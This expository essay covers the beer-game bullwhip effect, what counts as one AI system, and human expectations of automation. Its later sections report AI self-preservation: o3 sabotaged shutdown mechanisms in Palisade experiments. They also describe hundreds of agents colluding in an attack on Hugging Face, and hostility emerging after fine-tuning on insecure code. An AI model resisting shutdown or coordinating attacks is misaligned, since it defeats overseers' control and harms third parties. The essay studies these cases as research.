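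After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that climbed to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to between 0 and 12. They blamed the customers for demanding more beer and then losing interest just as it arrived. Some refused to believe the real figures, and few suggested that their own orders had caused the trouble. Sterman showed typical sketches but didn't report exactly how many players made this mistake.

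Later experiments tested whether uncertainty about customer demand caused the swings. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual practical reasons for large orders. The swings still grew along the chain. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue and colleagues found that the swings persisted even when demand was constant and every player knew it. They suggested that players order extra beer to protect themselves against their teammates' mistakes, a cause they called coordination risk. If so, some of the over-ordering is a reasonable response to unreliable teammates rather than a failure to understand the system.

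Real economies show a similar pattern. In US data for 1947 to 1987, Sterman found that production of materials fluctuated by about 10% around its trend and production of consumer goods by about 6%. This is consistent with the game but doesn't show that managers make the players' mistake. He thought it unlikely that a manager would forget his own company's orders, and more likely that companies don't know what their competitors have ordered.

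Players also blame each other. MIT Technology Review's *The Beer Game* (2013) describes a class in which a student on the winning team complained that some people had been slow to correct their mistakes. Sterman replied that the clever people could not all have ended up as retailers by chance. His earlier results also suggest that position matters, since wholesalers and distributors averaged about $630 in costs and retailers and factories about $380. The article concludes that firing people is usually futile, but Sterman's data include an exception. One factory player, on a team called Suds, took full account of the beer on order. His distributor's orders rose from 4 cases a week to 50, one of the largest swings in the study, but the factory's own orders rose by less.

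## What counts as one AI system, and where is it?

A company has no body, but people can check a register to see which companies exist. There is no such register for AI systems. Someone who says "the AI did it" may mean a file of numbers, one conversation, a named character or several hundred programs working together, and each of these begins, ends and goes wrong in its own way.

### Six things "the AI" can mean

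Training a language model produces its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. By themselves, the weights are only a file. To produce a reply, a computer loads them and uses them to calculate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to follow the text so far. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The weights don't change during this process, so anything specific to one conversation must come from its text.

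An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or task. It doesn't need a machine to itself, because one chip can work on many conversations at once. A conversation can outlast an instance. If the company passes a difficult question to a different model partway through a conversation, the first instance stops, and another reads everything written so far and continues.

The character is the personality that the user meets, with its name, manner and apparent values. An agent is a model together with its instructions, tools and any memory it keeps between tasks. A group is several agents that exchange messages or share work.

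| Candidate | It starts when | It ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | training produces that set of numbers | someone deletes the last copy |
| Instance | a computer begins running the model on one conversation or task | the run stops, or another model takes over |
| Conversation | the user sends the first message | someone deletes the record, so nobody can continue it |
| Character | training or written instructions establish it | no model presents it any more |
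| Agent | someone gives a model tools and a task | the task is over, or someone cuts off the tools and memory |
| Group of agents | the agents begin to exchange messages or share work | they stop doing so, even if each one keeps running |

Some of these endings are uncertain. A user may return to a conversation after a year, and a company can bring back a retired model if someone has kept the weights.

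### One mistake in 10,000 conversations

In a hypothetical case, a furniture shop uses one set of model weights to answer its customers, and on Monday morning 10,000 conversations are open. In 6,000 of them customers talk to Martha, who handles complaints, and in 4,000 to Max, who sells sofas. The shop created both characters through written instructions. All the conversations share one memory, a file of notes that the system can read and add to during any of them. At nine o'clock a customer tells Martha that the shop accepts returns for 90 days. The true limit is 30 days, but the system adds the claim to the notes, and by noon Martha and Max have promised 90 days to 300 other people.

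| If "the AI" is | How many? | What made the mistake? | What should the shop correct? | What does switching it off mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the weights | 1 | a model too ready to believe customers | the model, by retraining it | running the model nowhere, which stops all 10,000 conversations |
| an instance | 10,000 | the one that added the note, and perhaps the 300 that repeated it | each of those instances, by telling it the true limit | ending one run; the note remains |
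| a conversation | 10,000 | the one in which the customer made the claim, and perhaps 300 more | the record of each conversation | closing one conversation for good; the note remains |
| a character | 2 | Martha, and later Max as well | the characters' instructions | withdrawing Martha; Max goes on using the note |
| an agent | 1 or 2 | the agent whose memory contains the note | the memory, by deleting the note | cutting off the tools and memory; the model can still chat |
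| the group | 1 | an arrangement in which one conversation can mislead all the others | the rule about who may add notes | stopping everything, including any tasks scheduled for later |

Some of these counts could be different. There is one agent if shared memory defines an agent, and two if each set of instructions counts separately. There are as many instances as conversations only because the model hasn't changed. If the shop installs a new model on Monday night and every customer resumes their conversation on Tuesday, there will have been 20,000 instances but still 10,000 conversations.

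A customer who corrects Martha at five past nine and gets an apology has corrected only one of 10,000 conversations. Deleting the note is the quickest repair, but it leaves the false promise in 300 conversations, and the model will be just as likely to accept what the next customer says. The shop has to fix the memory, the open conversations, and either the model or the rule about notes. Correcting only one of the six things it might call "the AI" would leave part of the fault in place.

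### What are users talking to?

David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that chatbot users talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He thinks these entities have states that resemble beliefs and desires, which he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that Chalmers reached this answer partly by elimination. He rejected the model because it stays the same during a conversation and behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He also rejected the hardware, because successive replies may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server is answering other people at the same time. An instance fits better, but it doesn't last through a conversation in which the company changes models. Chalmers therefore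 chose the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

A real thing can be spread over many machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on computers in several parts of the world. The shopper still has one cart, and it contains what she put in it.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that the companion who seems to be present throughout a conversation is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument that a conversation of ten exchanges may be processed in ten different data centres, connected only by a written record. Birch compares this to one doctor taking over a patient from another. The new doctor can read the notes and continue the treatment,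 but the notes don't make the two doctors one person.

Keeling and Street reply that two doctors differ in their memories and temperaments, while two instances of one model are functional duplicates. If the second doctor had all the first one's memories and dispositions, it would be much less clear that the patient had lost his doctor. They admit this answer doesn't cover conversations that pass between different models.

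Keeling and Street's other reply resembles Ryle's answer to the visitor who couldn't find the university. They think Birch makes a category error by looking for the character inside the model, when it exists in the exchange between model and user. They compare it to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which one player plays a queen and the other a bard. But they accept that the queen and the bard have no minds of their own, because the two players' minds explain everything that happens. A sceptic could say the same of a chatbot's character, and *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) defends a similar view, that the character belongs to a game of make-believe. Keeling and Street answer that we need the character because nobody could predict a conversation from the program's calculations alone.

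Beckmann and Butlin think Birch underestimates how much connects one step of a conversation to the next. As a computer processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses them in later calculations. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the calculation at the 101st token draws on the earlier text through 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 channels, each carrying 128 numbers.

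Some of these results work somewhat like a plan. Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal activity representing "rabbit" before the model wrote the first word of that line. If the company changes models after "His hunger", the new model receives those two words but not the stored results, and it may finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude, against Chalmers, that the user is then dealing with a new individual.

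If the same model moves to another data centre, the new computer usually works through the transcript again with the same weights and gets almost exactly the same results, including the one for "rabbit". This gives some support to Birch's claim that a written record carries the conversation from one data centre to the next, but he leaves out how much the same weights can recover from that record.

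Beckmann and Butlin also changed the stored results without changing the transcript. In a conversation where Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted from its usual role as a helpful assistant, they altered the results stored for the model's earlier replies. Then they asked the original and altered versions "who are you?" ten times each. The original always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always answered that it was a "language model". The experiment is preliminary and used one fairly small model, but it suggests that stored results help to maintain a character.

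It is unclear whether a user who begins with a polite assistant and ends with a ghost has met one individual or two. People said that Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, was "no longer Gage", but hardly anyone thinks that a different man took his place. Beckmann and Butlin still take seriously the idea that a new character is a new individual. They acknowledge the drawback that the ghost would begin its existence with access to everything the assistant had done. They also consider a view on which every appearance of a character, in any conversation with the same model, belongs to one individual. On that view the furniture shop has two characters, whereas it has 10,000 if each conversation has its own.

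Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects to the assumption that there must be one individual to find. *The Pando Problem* (2025) takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 aspens in Utah that are all one clone, so the number of organisms depends on whether you count trunks or root systems. When Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, nobody asked whether his body or his mind had reached the summit, because a person's body and mind arrive together. People who worry that an AI is scheming or trying to escape from a data centre likewise assume that some particular thing is doing it, but they seldom say whether they mean the weights, an instance or a character.

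There may be no single correct answer. Murray Shanahan, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), suggests that "I" in a model's reply can refer to different things in different contexts. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on mechanical details and neglecting the experience of talking to these systems. But the mechanical details matter most to someone who has to repair the furniture shop's assistant.

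Birch expects the illusion of a lasting companion to persist whatever people learn about data centres, and would rather stop them from inferring that the companion is conscious. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* replies that people can resist both the illusion and the inference. Neither work tests whether users who know how the system works stop feeling that someone is there.

### The assumptions applied to agents

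Most of the six candidates have no single location. The weights may be in a dozen data centres at once and the agent's memory in another, while its tools change files on a customer's computer. Someone who wanted to confiscate Martha would not find all of it in one place.

It is just as hard to tell where one AI system ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which of them was responsible or how many there were.

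An incident in July 2026 showed that a single agent can be the wrong thing to examine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Studying any one of these agents alone would not have explained what the group did.

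Intuitions about identity fail for software because its copies are exact. A user can duplicate a conversation after the fifth reply and continue it in two windows, asking for a poem in one and a tax calculation in the other. Both conversations start with the same five replies, and neither is more the original than the other.

The assumption of fixed purpose also fails, because the weights that the furniture shop uses to sell sofas could also be used to write software for a bank. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent's goals come from its training, its developer's instructions, the user's requests and its accumulated memories. They add that nobody controls or observes all of these.

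The intuition that machines are passive is still partly right for AI. A model runs only when a program sends it text. To make an agent, programmers add a loop that passes the model's output to a tool, returns the tool's result to the model as new text, and repeats until the task is finished. The loop is ordinary software, but it can work for hours without anyone intervening, start other agents, and schedule tasks for later.

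### Switching off a copied system

The reassurance that you can always switch a machine off depends on the machine being in one place and not acting on its own, but an agent may run in several places and act unprompted. To switch off the furniture shop's assistant completely, someone would have to stop the model in every data centre that runs it for the shop, cancel any scheduled tasks, withdraw the passwords its tools use and decide what to do with its notes. The model's weights would still exist, so the shop could restart the assistant that afternoon. If somebody had copied the weights elsewhere, the shop couldn't prevent that person from running them.

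Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and how often they do so seems to depend on what the instructions say will be shut down. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour. In the first, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 runs out of 100. It did so less often when the researchers asked it to allow "the machine" to shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the instructions said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

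Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. It might also be a simpler effect of wording, because training text contains many stories in which characters fight harder when death is final. The results don't settle which explanation is right, but in either case, how people describe the system in its instructions can affect whether it lets them stop it.

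In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models would act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this will reduce the risk if the weights are the wrong unit to treat as one AI system. An instance with its own unfinished task may gain nothing from saved weights that will never be used to resume that task. A model whose instances all share one goal might not need the commitment, because ending one conversation would leave thousands of others pursuing the same goal.

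### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Many people would say the same of an AI agent and conclude that its makers told it to do everything it does.

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this described the machines she knew and proved nothing about later ones. Turing added that she might have been wrong even about the Analytical Engine, because it was universal and so could in principle have originated something if any digital machine could.

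Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had hurried when working out what to expect and got it wrong. He blamed the claim on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A person can write every line of a program and not know what it will do. Turing expected critics to reply that the surprise came from his own creative act and was no credit to the machine, but he thought the same was true of a surprise from a person or a book.

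His most important answer concerned learning. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind, which would be simpler than one imitating an adult's, and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He had taught one such "child machine" a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. Earlier in the paper, he had said he wanted to allow for machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked because they had built them largely by experiment.

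Language models are machines of that sort. Programmers write the training procedure, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's predictions. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and training can have effects that nobody asked for. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then expressed hostility to humans and gave violent advice in response to questions unrelated to code. Versions trained on secure code did not. Beckmann and Butlin think the original training had already made such answers possible and the insecure code only made them easier to elicit.

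Lovelace's remark is still true of the chips, which carry out each multiplication as the program directs, but not of the model's behavior, if knowing how to order something means being able to write down the rule for it or foresee the result. The researchers knew how to order the training, but the hostility surprised them.

### When "just software" is the right answer

Every calculation an AI system makes still happens on a chip in a building with an address, and some company owns the chip or pays for its use. The company chose the model, wrote the instructions and can stop running it. For many purposes, that is all anyone needs to know. If Martha promises a customer 90 days, the customer doesn't need to know whether there is one Martha or 6,000, because the customer's claim is against the shop.

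*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal case, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website that had wrongly told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after his journey. The airline argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay.

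Some philosophers go further and deny that there is an agent at all. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They argue that a living thing keeps itself in existence by its own activity and sets its own goals, while a language model does neither, and that what the model does has no direct effect on the model itself. They were writing about a chatbot that waited for questions. An agent that runs overnight and rewrites its own notes is affected by what it has done, at least if the notes count as part of it, but it still depends on people to keep it running.

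The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, holds that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings". Arbel and colleagues accept that law must be able to trace everything an AI does to a responsible person, which they call thin identity. They think law will also need thick identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can fall on the AI that misbehaved. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty.

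Their argument depends on a forecast that people will supervise agents less and less, so that fining the owner will no longer prevent enough harm. An agent organising a poetry reading does make choices its user never considered, but so do employees, and the law often makes employers pay for the results without deciding what the employee consists of.

Arbel and colleagues propose to create the missing unit by law, as an "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It would act only through a digital certificate that identifies it. Anyone it harmed would then have a company to sue, and its owners would be on record. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat of the harm would still have to find out whether the fault was in the weights, in one instance or in a note that hundreds of instances had read.

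## What do people expect of automated systems, and are they right?

A customer who asks the furniture shop's assistant about returns has to guess whether the answer is right and what else the assistant can help with, but she doesn't have to decide whether Martha is a character, an agent or a file of weights. People make similar guesses about every automated system they use. Researchers have studied where these guesses come from and, mostly in separate work, how often they are right.

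### Thing or person?

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that something must be accurate and unbiased because a machine produced it. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described it in 2008, and he and others have since extended it to other virtues. *Machine Heuristic* (2019), which he wrote with Jinyoung Kim, defines it as the rule that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. They had 160 people look for a plane ticket with the help of either a human or a machine chat agent, which then asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this preference was much stronger among people who believed in the heuristic, and the kind of agent made no difference to those who didn't. The participants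 only reported whether they intended to give their details, which is easier than actually giving them.

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a seven-item scale to measure the belief, using three studies with 1,129 participants in total. They also found six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Not all of these are favourable, but rigidity and fairness are compatible, since a machine that can't bend the rules can't bend them as a favour to anyone. Some people apply the opposite shortcut and assume that machines can't make subtle judgements. People who distrust other humans tend to think better of machines.

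Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued in the 1990s that people also apply social habits to computers without noticing. In an experiment that Nass and two colleagues published in 1994, participants worked with a computer tutor and then rated it. They gave it better ratings when they answered on the same computer than on a different one, as though they were being polite to it.

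Evelien Heyselaar repeated this experiment in 2023 and found no such politeness. She suggested that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new to them. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) mentions this kind of explanation along with an almost opposite one, that social responses develop with repeated exposure. If Heyselaar is right, people should gradually become less polite to chatbots. One failed replication can't settle whether she is, and a chatbot that converses in full sentences gives people many more social cues than a desktop computer did in 1994.

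### How much a description changes

Pauketat and colleagues tested what people infer from a description of an AI system. After three pilot studies with 374 people, they ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults, who read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the first experiment, 254 people read either that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals or that it could do neither. The description of Corion without these abilities is close to the assumption of passivity. In the second experiment, 256 people read either that Corion had sensations and moods or that it had none.

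People inferred capacities that the descriptions hadn't mentioned. Those who read that Corion was autonomous also rated it about 30 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, for capacities such as feeling pain. Those who read that it had feelings rated it about 37 points higher for autonomy. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of answers within them, was 1.30 for the first effect and 1.64 for the second. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

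The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, described both Corion's autonomy and its feelings, so that it could have either without the other. People then nearly stopped inferring one from the other. In the fourth experiment, the description of Corion's feelings accounted for 62% of the variation in how much feeling people saw in it, and the description of its autonomy for only 2%. People seem to assume that autonomy and feeling go together, as they do in people and animals, but readily drop the assumption when told otherwise.

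Describing the assistant, Corion, as autonomous also made AI in general seem more harmful to participants in all three experiments that varied autonomy, though the effect was small (d = 0.28 in the first). Describing it as having feelings had this effect in only one of three experiments. Neither description consistently affected support for banning advanced AI. These results concern a fictional assistant, and participants had little reason to doubt what they read about it, such as that it enjoyed a cool breeze.

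*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from November 2024 with 470 US adults who had no specialist knowledge. Some watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, which presented real language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The rest watched no video. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities. People who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and emotion (2.15 against 1.62). Nobody in any group thought that language models get hungry or tired.

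Cues therefore partly determine whether people treat machines as things or as persons, but their effect is limited. The companion video changed the ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while the gap between the ratings for thinking and emotion was nearly three points and appeared in every group. Most participants apparently regarded a language model as something that thinks fairly well and hardly feels, which fits neither an ordinary object nor a person.

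People who work with AI also disagree about whether it is a tool or a coworker. The debate recurred in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and on computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million Twitter posts. One participant in 2023 called the coworker idea "more a marketing ploy", while another was willing to call a chatbot an "early proto-entity". A researcher at a leading laboratory rejected both descriptions and instead described a cacophony of ten million personalities without an overall goal.

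Anthis and colleagues concluded that people reduce many differences between systems to a single scale from tool to coworker. Specialists, for example, distinguish how much the user controls from how much the machine does, and a system can score high or low on both. The study did not measure how common any view is. It recruited English-speaking professionals through LinkedIn, and although it was published in 2026, its interviews describe how they saw AI in 2023.

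### Pilots and the flight-management system

Even a vague expectation can be good enough, so we also need to know how well people predict what a system will do. Some of the best evidence comes from airline pilots, who have long training and strong reasons to predict correctly.

An airliner's flight-management system follows a planned route by controlling the aircraft's course, height and speed. It has many modes, and the same pilot action can have different results in different modes. The system can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a certain height. This makes it what von Foerster called a non-trivial machine. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation in the 1980s, reported that pilots often asked what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next.

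Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested this in a 1994 study. They had 20 experienced pilots fly a Boeing 737-300 simulator through a scenario designed to reveal gaps in their understanding. The pilots handled routine tasks well and struggled mostly in unusual situations when time was short. Sarter and Woods traced these difficulties to pilots losing track of which mode was active or not knowing how the modes worked together. Engineers now call it an automation surprise when a system does something its operators didn't expect and can't readily explain.

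In a later study, published in 2000, Sarter and Woods put pilots in a simulator of the more highly automated Airbus A320. Pilots of the older aircraft had often done the wrong thing for the mode they were in. The automation still surprised pilots on the A320, but their more common error was to step in late, or not at all, when it did something undesirable on its own. A pilot who has given no instruction has less reason to check what happened next. The assumption of passivity may add to this, because it leads people to expect a machine left alone to carry on as before.

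In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 descended much too steeply near Strasbourg and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably confused two modes of the automated system and intended to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, at which the plane would have lost less than 1,000 feet a minute. In the other mode, 33 on the same display meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

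Sarter and Woods chose situations that would expose misunderstandings, so their results don't measure how often such surprises happen on ordinary flights. The studies do show that people can use a machine for thousands of hours, learn how it behaves in common situations, and still have a poor understanding of how it behaves in rare ones.

### Drivers who don't drive

Drivers get far less training than pilots. Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three such systems. It found that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully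 self-driving.

The systems and their buyers differ. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, so its owners may have had more reason for confidence. But none of the three systems was self-driving, and all of these owners had used theirs regularly.

A name alone can influence what drivers expect. In an earlier survey, from 2019, the institute gave about 2,000 people the names of five systems without saying which manufacturer made them. Nearly half thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with no more than a third for each of the other names. Like the videos in Chen and colleagues' study, the name was a cue, but it affected what people believed the machine could do, and a driver who is wrong about that may die.

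### Judging a language model by one answer

People usually judge what a language model can do by asking it a few questions and guessing how it would do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern of these guesses the human generalization function. Given one question and the model's answer, the function gives a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

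These guesses matter because people rely on them to decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. A user who sees the weaker model fail at calculus gives it only the arithmetic, and gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones. A user who sees the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus trusts it with all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the second user ends up worse off than the first, despite having the better model.

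The researchers used an online survey to collect 18,972 examples of how people generalise. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and then revised or kept the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

A pilot study showed that, for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. From the text of a new pair, BERT could predict quite well whether people would revise their estimate, scoring 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. So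 people generalise in consistent ways, even if they generalise wrongly.

BERT also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). This resembles algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence quickly in an automated system after seeing it make a mistake.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the answers of eight real models. For each question they calculated

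score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the belief that it would be right, and α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). If both matter equally, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer is 99 times as important, as it might be in medicine, the threshold is 99%.

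| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

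The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so it is roughly the average doubt people would have had about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, against about 61% for Alpaca, the least capable model in the table. That one-point difference could easily be due to chance, since it was estimated from 500 sampled pairs using beliefs supplied by BERT. The score is also scaled so that GPT-4 gets almost no credit at this threshold for making fewer mistakes. There is firmer evidence that people would have been too confident in every model in the study on the questions it got wrong.

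All eight models are now out of date, and current ones get far fewer of these questions wrong, so the ranking can't guide anyone choosing a model today. But the method of comparing people's beliefs with a model's answers will work with any model. Vafa and colleagues recommended collecting the beliefs again over time, because people may generalise differently once they know these systems better. They studied inferences from a single answer, whereas someone who has used a chatbot for a year has seen thousands.

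### Long answers and confident answers

Two studies from 2025 instead measured whether people can tell if an answer in front of them is right. They included answers from a somewhat newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared users' confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer before giving one. Users normally don't see these probabilities, which are often a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. Participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

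The researchers looked for two gaps between users' confidence in the answers and the model's probabilities. The first was in calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, 60 of which are right, is overconfident by 20 points. The second was in discrimination, which means being more confident about right answers than about wrong ones. Users did worse than the model's probabilities on both. They generally overestimated the answers' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

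Longer explanations made users more confident but didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's probabilities, expressing doubt where the probability was low, both gaps shrank. Much of the error therefore came from the wording of the default explanations, which didn't convey information that users needed and the system already had.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in August 2025, when they repeated their video experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions, reading a response from a fictional system called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. They agreed with it about 71% of the time when it was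 right and 80% when it was wrong, a difference that may be due to chance. On those figures, they got about 45% of the questions right, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

They did notice contradictions, which reduced agreement from 85% to 62%. People can check whether an explanation is consistent without the specialist knowledge needed to check whether it is true. The test was harsher than ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that few people could answer and made Theta wrong far more often than a real system would be.

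The experiment also shows why survey answers are a poor substitute for behaviour. The companion video again led people to attribute more thought and feeling to language models, but it didn't make them follow Theta more often. Overall agreement was between 74% and 77% in every group. The machine video's one effect was that people who had watched it followed self-contradictory answers only 57% of the time. People's beliefs about a machine's mind seem only loosely connected to how much they rely on its answers, at least for trivia questions with nothing at stake.

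### The pattern of human ability

Most of these mistakes make sense if people are applying what they know about human ability to machines. Human skills tend to build on one another. Someone who can solve a difficult economics problem can almost certainly do the arithmetic in it, so success on a hard task is good evidence of success on many easier ones. Likewise, someone who fails at simple arithmetic probably can't do the economics.

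Vafa and colleagues found signs of both inferences. In one example, BERT predicted that people's expectations about a hard chemistry question would change little after they saw a model answer an easy question about colour correctly, but would fall if they saw it get the colour question wrong. The researchers warn that not every pair of questions follows this pattern.

A language model's abilities don't have to build on one another, because it learned them from text rather than by working through a school syllabus. Llama-2 (70B) correctly calculated how much of an increase in income people would spend, but failed a short sum. It solved one puzzle about footballers swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording. It correctly stated what Hume thought morality was based on, but couldn't identify which of two simple stories described a clearly wrong act. In each case, people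 who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right too.

Newer models don't make all of these mistakes. In a 2024 study of several families of language models, Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that the models failed more often on tasks that people considered harder. But they found no level of difficulty low enough for a user to rely on every answer.

The same habit of thought helps explain why people trust long answers. A person who can explain something at length usually knows about it, but a language model can produce a paragraph about anything. The habit may also lead drivers to trust partial automation too much. A human who had steered smoothly round motorway bends for an hour would notice a fire engine parked in the lane ahead, but partial automation can steer just as smoothly and still fail to detect it.

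It explains the pilots' surprises less well, because these came from not knowing which mode the system was in, rather than from being misled by an impressive performance on a harder task. Still, Sarter and Woods compared cockpit automation to a team member who is powerful and acts independently but communicates badly. A human copilot would normally say something before starting an unexpected descent, so a pilot who is used to that may take the automation's silence to mean that nothing has changed.

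Mistakes about what a system can do also affect skilled work. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic business tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those who used it worked faster and better. On a task the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The researchers called the border between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it.

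### Do regular users do better?

Many of these studies tested people on a system they had only just met, so they may underestimate what users learn. Some of Chen and colleagues' results suggest this. People who had watched the companion video rated language models' thinking at 5.83 if they hadn't yet worked with Theta's answers and at 5.41 if they had. Ratings were also lower in August 2025 than nine months earlier (5.22 against 5.58), perhaps because the public had become more familiar with chatbots, though the two samples were different people. Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, and the models had improved in the meantime.

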